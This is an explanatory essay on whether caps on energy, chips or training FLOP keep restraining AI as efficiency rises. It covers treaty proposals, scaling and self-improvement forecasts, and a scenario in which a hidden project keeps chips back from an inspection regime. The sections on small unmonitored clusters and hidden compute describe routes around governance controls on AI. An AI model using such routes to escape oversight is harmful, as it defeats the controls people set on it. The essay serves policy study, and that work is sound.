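# Do limits on energy, chips or computing operations still limit AI as efficiency improves?

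## What an input cap limits, and what it leaves free

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on electricity, specialised chips, and the arithmetic operations those chips perform. Some proposals to slow or restrain AI development would set an *input cap*, a limit on one of these inputs. Input caps appeal to lawmakers because inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters, whereas researchers still disagree about how to measure what an AI system can do. But developers get more capability out of the same inputs every year, and AI systems now do part of the research behind those gains. A cap may therefore restrain AI systems less over time, even if everyone obeys it.

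Suppose a law forbids anyone to train an AI system with more than 10²⁵ operations, and suppose methods improve so that each year a given result takes a third of the operations it took the year before. After one year, a training run at the legal limit achieves what would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ operations with the methods in use when the law passed. After three years, a run at the same limit achieves what would have taken 27 times as many operations, or 2.7 × 10²⁶. Whether the law still serves its purpose depends on what its drafters wanted to prevent, and on whether methods would keep improving threefold a year if every developer were held to 10²⁵ operations.

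### Compute, and why developers want more of it

*Compute* means the computing work used to train or run an AI system, or the hardware capacity available for that work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on ways to pace AI development, calls compute a frontier lab's main input. A lab divides its compute among research into stronger models, research into safety, and serving customers.

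Computing work is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for numbers with a decimal point. FLOP is a quantity and FLOP/s (operations per second) is a speed, like miles and miles per hour. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated speed. Ten thousand H100s working at half that speed reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days, while one H100 at the same speed would need more than 600 years.

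Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on, until the model predicts its training data well. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, so 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to train a model of 300 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Running the finished model, or *inference*, takes much less hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the number of chips needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000, and the number needed to run it at only a few. But developers can still gain some performance after training by using more computation at inference, because current "reasoning" models do better when they work on a problem for longer.

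Developers have spent more and more on training because it has produced better models. Researchers have fitted curves, known as scaling laws, that relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on where AI might go after it reaches human level, describes these laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but cites cases where the simple versions fail. It estimates that the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Because returns diminish, each advance takes a large increase in compute. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, a guide to using compute in regulation, estimates that a new generation of models generally needs about ten times the training compute of the last. At that rate, the factor of 27 in the example equals nearly one and a half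 generations of models.

### From energy to capability

Between the electricity meter and the finished model there are several steps, and each has its own efficiency:

**effective compute = energy × FLOP per joule × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency**

FLOP per joule is one measure of *hardware efficiency*; others are FLOP per chip and FLOP per dollar. *Utilisation* is the share of the hardware's capacity that a job uses. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Multiplying energy by FLOP per joule and by utilisation gives the FLOP that a developer gets. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a study of the material limits on computation, combines the last two factors into a single "sustained efficiency" and treats compute as energy times that figure.

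*Algorithmic efficiency* is the capability a developer obtains per FLOP. It rises with better algorithms, data and training methods, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, prefers the term "software progress". *Effective compute* is the FLOP used multiplied by the factor by which algorithmic efficiency has grown since a reference date. The developer in the example, with 10²⁵ FLOP, has 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute after three years. Genewein and colleagues write that better algorithms have the same effect as a larger fleet of chips.

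A cap on energy fixes only the first term. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, comes close to such a cap. It would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes certain protections, and one of its tests for what counts as an AI data centre is a power capacity above 20 megawatts. *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (Fortune, 2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. As an illustration, suppose an existing 20-megawatt site trains one model for 100 days, performs 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule with cooling included, and uses half its capacity. The run comes to about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the owner then installs chips that are twice as efficient, engineers raise utilisation from 50 to 60 percent, and researchers improve methods threefold a year for two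 years, effective compute rises about 22-fold, to 1.1 × 10²⁷, and the site draws no more power than before. Better methods contribute a factor of nine and the new chips a factor of two. The bill forbids "upgrading" without defining it, so it is unclear whether putting new chips in old racks would break the law.

Other caps fix other parts of the chain.

| The cap fixes | Still free to rise |
|---|---|
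| Energy | FLOP per joule, utilisation, algorithmic efficiency |
| Number of chips | Performance per chip, running time, utilisation, algorithmic efficiency |
| Combined speed of the chips (FLOP/s) | Running time, utilisation, algorithmic efficiency |
| FLOP per training run | Algorithmic efficiency |

Some of the free terms have more room to grow than others. Utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent, so a developer who already uses half the hardware's capacity can at most double it. Running time is limited by how long a developer is willing to wait, since a run that takes two years instead of three months produces eight times the FLOP but delivers a model built on two-year-old methods. A limit in megawatts also leaves running time free, because it caps power rather than energy. Performance per chip and algorithmic efficiency have no limits as near as these.

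A cap's effect also depends on how computing is measured. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes caps on hardware from caps on total operations. Its example of a hardware cap is 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, which allows an owner five H100s or sixteen of the older A100s. Better chips would loosen a cap of five chips of any kind, but they do not loosen this one, because it limits total speed. The paper's caps on operations would limit each actor's total over a period, such as 10²¹ FLOP a month, whereas the law in the opening example limits each run and allows any number of runs.

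A cap on FLOP looks like the tightest of these, since better hardware does not loosen it. The European Union's AI Act names hardware efficiency among the reasons for revising its FLOP threshold, but Heim points out that better hardware makes 10²⁵ FLOP cheaper without changing what 10²⁵ FLOP can achieve. However, a cap on FLOP per training run covers less than a cap on energy or chips, which limits everything a lab does with them, including its experiments and the number of copies of a model it can run. The FLOP cap does not stop a lab from running the model for longer, and depending on the drafting it may miss work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model on examples of good answers. Heim estimates that such work can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. He advises regulators to leave it out of the count, because it is hard to track, and to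 set the threshold low enough to allow for it.

### What effective compute leaves out

Effective compute summarizes a lot in one number. If a new method is "27 times better", the old method would need 27 times as much compute to match it. This multiple is called the *compute-equivalent gain*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In the opening example, f(2.7 × 10²⁶) = 27.

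The gain is written as a function because it may differ with the size of the training run. Some improvements are *scale-dependent*, meaning their compute-equivalent gain grows with the run. If most progress is scale-dependent, a developer held at 10²⁵ FLOP gets less from each new method than an uncapped rival does, and the threefold rate that analysts measured while training runs were growing will overstate progress after they stop growing.

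*Distillation* causes a different problem, because a developer who trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one can match much of its ability with far less compute. Epoch AI points out that this does not raise the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute, since somebody had to train the stronger model first. The effect on a cap therefore depends on whether a stronger model already exists, trained either before the cap or in a country outside it.

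A developer can also use an efficiency gain to reach the same capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures these two effects separately. A large lab at its cap will pursue higher capability, while a small group that no inspector watches will use less compute to reach a capability that already exists. At a threefold gain per year, a training run that fills 10,000 chips today needs only about 1,100 in two years, which brings older capabilities within reach of groups too small for the cap to affect.

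### Two senses of "binding"

Economists call a limit binding when it changes what people do. For AI, the word has two distinct meanings. A cap is *binding on the input* if a developer would use more of the input without the cap. It is *binding on capability* if it keeps AI systems below the level of capability it was meant to prevent.

Suppose the cap of 10²⁵ FLOP is meant to prevent systems that can design biological weapons, and that training such a system with current methods would take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twenty times the limit. (Nobody knows the real figure.) If better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, such a system could be trained within the cap after about two years and nine months. Throughout that time and afterwards, developers want to train larger models and can afford to, so the cap still limits how much computing they use. But from the third year it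 no longer keeps them from reaching the dangerous capability. A cap cannot limit capability without also limiting computing, because if no one wants to exceed the cap, something else is limiting capability.

Much of the apparent evidence for caps supports only the claim that labs want more of an input than they can get. Labs can lobby against a limit, queue for grid connections or pay high prices for chips while their models continue to improve.

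A cap is still useful if developers eventually work around it, because it delays them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute now grows about tenfold a year, from better hardware (1.5-fold), more investment (2.5-fold) and better algorithms (3-fold). At that pace, an uncapped developer starting from 10²⁵ FLOP would cover the factor of twenty in about 16 months, so the cap in the example delays developers by about that long. Some advocates claim only a similar delay for their own proposals. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of its compute that a company may use to make models more capable. They estimate that a limit of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration driven by AI systems that improve AI, by about a year. They want governments to use that year to set up something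 more durable.

### Bans and triggers

A *threshold* is a level of compute at which a legal duty or a prohibition begins. Most thresholds now in law only impose duties. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer then takes on additional obligations. The developer may still train that model, or one ten times larger. Heim thinks of such a threshold as a first filter, an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

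Actual prohibitions exist only as proposals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would constrain developers immediately, since by their figures training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

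Rising efficiency weakens triggers and bans in different ways. Under a trigger, capable models fall below the threshold and escape scrutiny, which regulators can partly fix by also looking at other signs, such as test results or numbers of users. Under a ban, it becomes legal to build the capability that the ban was meant to prevent. Only the ban is an input cap in the strict sense, so it should not be judged by the record of laws that were never meant to stop anyone from building a model.

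### Capped systems that do research

The threefold rate of improvement in methods comes from researchers, and more and more of those researchers are AI systems. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The company also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and a newer model reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. A small test program probably has more room for speedups than the code behind a frontier training run, so the factor of 52 will not carry over. But a cap on energy or chips does not limit gains from faster code on the same hardware.

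Better methods produce a more capable AI model under the same cap, and that model helps find better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds its baseline model around this loop and holds training compute fixed, as it would be for a capped developer. The paper's rough calibration suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating by itself, though it appears to be getting stronger. The paper lists the need for compute to run experiments among the things that could weaken the loop. A cap on energy or chips also limits these experiments, and a research system that cannot test its ideas may not get far.

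People disagree about input caps mainly because they expect that loop to behave differently once compute stops growing. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that fixed caps eventually stop working, because efficiency gains bring dangerous capabilities within the permitted amount of compute. Others think caps keep working, because developers need growing amounts of compute to find efficiency gains and benefit from them, so a cap slows the gains too. A third view is that a cap on inputs needs a further limit beside it, either on research, as in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, or on capability itself. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a limit on capability, under which developers would agree not to train models that predict text better than a set level. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assess this proposal in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

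## The case that input caps wear out

Some of the people who argue most firmly that input caps wear out also want governments to adopt them. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that regards superintelligence (AI far better than people at every cognitive task) as a threat to human survival. He helped draft the treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. In that draft, Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained at the limit more capable, "potentially much more", by the time the treaty takes effect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which recommends regulating AI through compute, also acknowledges that progress in hardware and software will weaken many of the mechanisms it describes. The open questions are how long a fixed cap stays effective and whether governments can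 repair it.

### Models that slip under the line

An early version of the argument concerned laws that impose duties rather than caps. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the two best-known thresholds of the time, 10²⁶ FLOP in a U.S. executive order and 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Part of Hooker's evidence comes from a public leaderboard of open models. In about two years, the average top score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 39 percent to 77 percent, and more and more of the large models scored below the best small one. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker credits cleaner training data, distillation, fine-tuning and tools that let a finished model look up information, several of which add almost nothing to the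 FLOP count. As a result, more of the models that should be audited fall below the compute threshold each year.

Comparisons like these can overstate the fall in compute because they count only parameters. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a twentieth of the parameters, trained on five times as much text, needs a quarter of the FLOP rather than a twentieth.

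Hooker also makes a separate objection, that nobody had justified the figures 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. The U.S. order set a lower line of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data, and at least one model used six times that much without, in her judgement, posing a clearly different risk. Rising efficiency makes a line that was set too low more accurate for a while, but worsens one that was set too high. The U.S. government revoked its order in January 2025. The EU's line remains at 10²⁵, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the Act permits revisions but gives no formula for them.

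A threshold may also speed up the efficiency gains that weaken it. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a legal threshold gives developers another reason to find ways to use less compute. That incentive is probably weak where crossing the threshold only means extra paperwork. It would be much stronger under a ban, because better methods would be the main legal way to build a better model. Barnett's 2025 study of caps raises the similar possibility that scarcity could push researchers towards innovations that suit small training runs, which a cap doesn't restrict.

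### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Cheaper training helps small developers and large ones in different ways, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of the difference. They write a model's performance *p* as

**p = f_a(f_h(i))**

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts the money into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the *access effect*). A given budget also buys more performance each year, which lets the biggest spenders reach abilities that no one has had before (the *performance effect*). The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of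 labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Under a cap on FLOP, only f_a can rise. If the cap is the same for every developer, the performance effect keeps improving the best legal model, so new abilities still appear at the cap, but later than they would have without it. The access effect then makes those abilities available to smaller developers.

A cap on only some developers works differently, because the others advance unhindered and the access effect lets the capped ones follow. A developer held to a tenth of the uncapped developers' compute trails them by the time it takes efficiency to rise tenfold. That is about three and a half years if the compute needed for a given capability falls 1.9-fold a year, two years if it falls threefold and one year if it falls tenfold. The delay grows if the uncapped developers keep spending more, and shrinks if they release their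 models. Such a cap can preserve a tenfold handicap indefinitely, so it may suit a government that wants to keep a rival behind, though the rival will still eventually reach any fixed level of capability.

### Barnett's two failures

Barnett applies this reasoning to a ban on large training runs. Such a ban works only while models trained below the limit remain safe and training a dangerous model still requires a cluster large enough to monitor.

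Input caps first fail when better methods let developers train a dangerous model without exceeding the legal limit. Governments can respond by lowering the limit. Caps fail again when such a model can be trained on clusters so small that nobody monitors them. Lowering the limit does not help much then, because the owners can ignore it without being detected. Governments would have to find and monitor smaller clusters, of which there are many more. Barnett describes an extreme case in which a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model. By then, he writes, compute-based governance "would likely become infeasible".

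His broad standard for danger covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help someone build such a model, and models that someone could modify into either kind. A model that automates AI research may qualify, so the limit could first fail well before anyone can stay within it and train a model that can design weapons.

A single failure may be enough to defeat a cap, because the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, a few chips can run a copy, and no known method lets one state prove to another that it has deleted every copy of a model. Barnett therefore relies almost entirely on preventing the training.

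Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to undo. Losing track of existing chips is "difficult" to reverse, while continued algorithmic progress is "almost impossible". He gives no separate argument for the second rating, but his remarks on deleting models suggest one. Police can find a chip and switch it off, but a training method is a few pages of text and some code, which no government can recall once its inventors publish it. Even if a method is never published, the people who worked on it remember it. Barnett wants limits on research and expects any pause longer than a few months to need them, so he does not think that progress is unstoppable, but such limits can only protect the margin that remains when they begin.

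### Sixteen chips for a year

The treaty draft is specific enough to put rough dates on both failures. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025. At an H100's rated speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and 40 percent utilisation, a year's work comes to

**16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP**

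That is enough to train a model of 40 billion parameters on about 830 billion tokens, and is twenty times the 10²² FLOP at which the treaty requires approval. The cluster would pass that threshold after 18 days, and its owners would be breaking the law for the rest of the year, but no inspector would be monitoring the chips.

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, 500 times what the cluster can do. If that requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the cluster can start a sufficient run after ln 500 / ln *g* years. The table gives that date, the date when the requirement drops below the level the treaty bans, and the date when one H100 would be enough.

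| Compute needed falls each year by | Fits the 10²⁴ FLOP limit | Fits 16 H100s for a year | Fits one H100 for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 7.2 years | 9.7 years | 14 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.7 years | 8.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |

Barnett cites estimates of yearly efficiency gains from 3-fold to 60-fold. The range is wide partly because analysts measure different things. The rate of improvement affects the date more than the initial compute requirement does. If the capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much compute as assumed, the small cluster would reach it in 7.8 years instead of 5.7 at threefold yearly gains.

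Tightening the rule on clusters does not add much time either. Cutting the allowance from 16 chips to one adds two and a half years if efficiency triples each year, and a little over one year if it grows tenfold. Governments might be able to monitor clusters that small using on-chip meters that count operations. But Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, plus four more years to get them into wide enough use. If efficiency triples each year, the meters would reach that point around the time the 16-chip rule failed, or up to about two years later.

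All these dates rest on assumptions, several of which may make the danger look closer than it is. The dates assume that the compute needed falls at a steady rate through a 500-fold reduction, even though the treaty would constrain large developers and restrict their research. They also assume that methods that save compute in a huge run save as much in a small one, and that the cluster's owners have good data, skilled engineers and the best methods, and wait a year for the result. The owners may not have the best methods because, as Pilz and colleagues note, advances that companies keep secret reach outsiders only through leaks, job moves and independent rediscovery. OpenAI described the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023.

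Other assumptions err in the opposite direction. The example assumes the group trains from scratch on one cluster, but it could start from a published model or link several clusters. Linking ten would bring the threefold date forward by two years if no performance were lost. Running the finished model for longer might also add capability, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns. Cheaper chips do not change the table, because the treaty's limit is based on computing speed, not price, but they increase the number of people who could try. If price performance keeps doubling every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report it did from 2006 to 2021, the $500,000 cluster will cost about $70,000 when the threefold date arrives.

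### Whether a lead helps

In the model that Pilz and colleagues describe, large developers keep their lead because the efficiency gain that helps a small developer catch up also advances the frontier. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If so, dangerous abilities should usually appear first at a few large companies, where governments can look for them. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the interval before others can reproduce an ability the "critical period". They want governments to use it for testing, warnings and defences, and think that oversight of the largest developers can address the worst risks "at least for a time".

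This answers the worry about competition well, but it answers the worry about safety only for some dangers. In computer security, a lead lets a company with a better model find and fix flaws before someone with a weaker one exploits them. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous because a better model exists elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a somewhat weaker one. A lead also doesn't help against a model that no one can control. The leading companies might recognise the danger and refuse to deploy such a model, but as efficiency rises, more developers could build one, and eventually one of them might deploy it. In the conference version of their paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) accept that compute oversight and defensive tools may both be inadequate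 against dangers of this kind, and mention moratoria on particular areas of research.

A few relevant abilities may already require less computing than any plausible cap would allow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, by their figures, and the 16-chip cluster could do that much work in under five hours. They think similar tools could contribute to a weapon, though AlphaFold itself is not one. They still expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

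A cap on everyone also shortens the critical period. Without one, at threefold a year, a company that can afford 10²⁶ FLOP has the capability today, and the 16-chip group can start training it 5.7 years later. Under the treaty's fixed limit, no one may train it for 4.2 years, and the small group can start a year and a half after that. People who regard the capability's first appearance as the disaster will accept a shorter critical period in exchange for the delay, but people who are counting on time to prepare defences may not. If governments then lower the limit to keep the capability illegal, as Barnett says they must, but leave the 16-chip allowance unchanged, the first group to train it may be unmonitored.

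## The case that input caps keep holding

The group with 16 chips can start training the dangerous model after 5.7 years only if methods keep improving threefold a year while a treaty limits researchers' compute. People who expect caps to last doubt that methods can improve that fast under such a limit, because researchers find better methods largely by using compute.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a scenario in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the project's online discussion of it, one person who had worked on the scenario favoured a variant that lets research on algorithms continue but heavily restricts the supply of chips, and guessed that this alone could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. The comment gives no calculation, but its reasoning is easy to reconstruct.

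### Three uses of compute

A developer needs compute for the final training run and for experiments, in which researchers train smaller models with and without a new idea to see whether it helps. It also needs compute to run AI models that do research, since each copy occupies chips while it writes code or designs experiments.

If the law caps a developer's total stock of chips, the developer has to divide them between running AI researchers, testing their ideas and training the improved model, so more chips for one use leave fewer for the others. Researchers can shrink their experiments, but some improvements help only in large runs, and small tests may miss those. Efficiency gains ease this constraint somewhat, because better methods also reduce the computing needed for experiments and AI researchers. AI can therefore still improve AI under a cap on the total stock, but only with a fixed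 amount of hardware.

### A forecast of slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) quantifies this argument. It measures capability by *time horizon*, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found that the time horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew exponentially over roughly the same period.

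Their model has two equations:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ measures how much running more experiments speeds up progress.

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency soon settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also argue that F is a power law, with an exponent γ, which gives

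**growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)**

They put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, a lab that doubles its compute for both training and experiments eventually multiplies its time horizon by about 1.85. The larger training run contributes a factor of 1.37, and better methods from the extra experiments contribute 1.35. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

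The second equation has no term for researchers, human or AI, so adding a million AI researchers would not speed up progress in this model unless they also had more compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues state that the model rules out a software-only acceleration by assumption. Its forecasts are therefore not evidence against one.

The slowdown in this study comes from budget limits rather than law. It is based on OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, as the press reported them in September 2025. Those projections roughly follow the old trend until about 2028 and then flatten. On that path, AI agents reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, they reach it seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers pass the easier ones before the slowdown starts.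 If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, the delays grow, and the one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model's first equation on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same training methods. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95 percent after a correction for how much data each model saw. That is a good fit over about four orders of magnitude, though they don't consider two families decisive. The test provides no evidence about the second equation, which is the one that matters for caps. Compute and time horizon both grew steadily for years, but so did many other things, including the number of people working on AI, so it is hard to isolate the effect of compute.

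An appendix does add human researchers, giving labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and compute one-third. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing about 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50, so the forecast barely changes. But AI systems that do research could multiply much faster than staff. If research labour grew tenfold a year, then under the same formula, methods would improve more than fourfold a year even with no growth in experimental compute. Whether labour can replace compute that easily is in dispute, and AI systems that do research also need chips.

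### If compute stops growing

A cap on the total stock is harsher than OpenAI's budget, because it stops compute from growing altogether. The second equation covers that case too. With E constant,

**A(t) = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)**

where *g* is the rate at which methods were improving when the freeze began (ln 3, or about 1.1, for a threefold gain per year) and A starts at 1. Methods never stop improving, but each further doubling takes longer than the last. The estimate of 0.95 fixes only the ratio of λ to β, so the table tries two values of λ. At λ = 1, twice as many experiments bring twice the speed, and at λ = 0.5 they bring 41 percent more.

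| Fall in compute needed | Threefold every year | Experiments frozen, λ = 0.5 | Experiments frozen, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 2.7 years | 6.6 years | 19 years |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 18 years | 109 years |
| 500-fold | 5.7 years | 44 years | about 600 years |

The 20-fold row is the biological-weapons model that needs twenty times the legal limit. The other two rows apply the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit and its 16-chip allowance to a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The 600-year figure isn't a literal forecast, since it stretches an equation meant for years of rapid growth across several centuries. Still, the table shows how heavily the early dates depend on assuming a steady rate. If experiments matter even half as much as assumed here, a cap on the total stock could last for decades, rather than the five years that a simple extrapolation gives. If AI researchers can make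 progress without many experiments, the first column is closer to the truth, and even its dates may be too late.

The table also assumes a cap on computing speed. A cap on electricity would let experimental compute go on growing as chips improve.

### Caps that count only single runs

A limit on single training runs, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP ban, does not restrict most of a lab's experiments or any of its AI researchers. The equation for time horizon gives a rough estimate of the effect. If training compute stops growing but experimental compute keeps growing at its old pace, only the second term in the bracket remains, and the time horizon doubles about every 14 months instead of every seven. If both stop growing, growth in the time horizon eventually falls towards zero. In one robustness check, Whitfill and colleagues assume, based on an Epoch AI estimate, that final training runs use a tenth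 of OpenAI's research and training compute. If that is roughly right, a limit on the size of final runs leaves nine-tenths of the compute unrestricted, and the lab can move much of the remaining tenth into experiments.

A limit on single runs would probably do a little better than this, since it also forbids the largest experiments, so a lab could not test a new method at full scale. But the argument that a cap keeps holding because it slows research applies mainly to caps on the total stock and to quotas on total operations, such as the monthly quota in Barnett's 2025 study. Larsen and Dean's proposed limit on capability work would also cover experiments.

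### A hidden project with few chips

Inspectors enforcing a cap on the total stock of chips will always miss some. The AI Futures Project expects whoever holds the missed chips to make slow progress, for the same reason it expects caps to work.

In the scenario, the US and China move their AI chips into data centres that each side may audit, but one country secretly keeps some back. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that sales records and inspections would trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips. In a podcast episode about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare.

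Estimates of how much compute remains hidden differ by a factor of three. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project estimated that the hidden project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research. Another reader quoted a median of 1.5 million from the AI Futures Project's own supplement, and a reply noted that this figure does not account for detection. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, gives a median of about 0.5 percent of world compute, or about a million H100-equivalents.

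The second equation from the forecast converts the handicap into time. Suppose the hidden project uses all its chips for experiments, the open world uses 100 million, and λ is 0.5, so research speed rises with the square root of compute.

| Source of the estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Time to match one year of open research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, reply to a reader | 500,000 | 0.25% | 14 years |
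| *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* | 1 million | 0.5% | 10 years |
| Supplement's median, before detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 8 years |
| *Introducing Plan A* | 3 million | 1.5% | 6 years |

In the scenario, an open race reaches superintelligence in 2031 but a hidden project only in about 2044. One baffled reader asked why one year of work should take more than ten. The reply was that compute is a key driver of progress and the hidden project has very little of it. The first row of the table suggests that this answer is at least coherent. Alexander reports a lag "somewhere north of a decade" even with 1.5 percent of the chips hidden, and a lag that long would require experiments to matter more than the square root implies.

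A hidden project would struggle to make up the shortfall elsewhere. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Alexander's blog, puts the largest successful training run on scattered hardware at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. It also cites an estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Chips also wear out, and a hidden project could not easily buy replacements. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion thought most chips would fail after about five years of use.

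Methods are harder to keep from a hidden project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that about 38 percent of all progress in capability would leak to a hidden project in usable form if companies had to publish their training code, and 7 percent under the strictest secrecy. In the scenario, governments limit the harm by slowing research on algorithms directly, so scarce chips are only part of the reason the hidden project lags so far behind. If governments capped only compute, developers elsewhere would keep publishing better methods and the hidden project would keep collecting them. Even with the full plan in place, the paper estimates a risk of around 20 percent that a hidden project overtakes the projects under the agreement or comes close enough to force governments to respond.

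The hidden project is so far behind partly because the open world has 200 million chips. If a strict cap on everyone led governments to dismantle most of those chips, the hidden project would work no faster, but it would have far less to catch up with. The AI Futures Project raises this objection to proposals to shut down the chip industry. It argues that a secret stock of 100,000 chips would hardly matter in its own scenario, but might give its owner a real advantage in a world that had given up advanced computing.

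### What a delay is worth

Many supporters of caps claim only that a cap will last long enough to be useful. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the position behind *AI 2040* is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Alexander agrees with Barnett that caps fail once people can train a dangerous AI on hardware too modest to monitor, but he expects that to take a few decades and wants governments to finish the necessary work before then.

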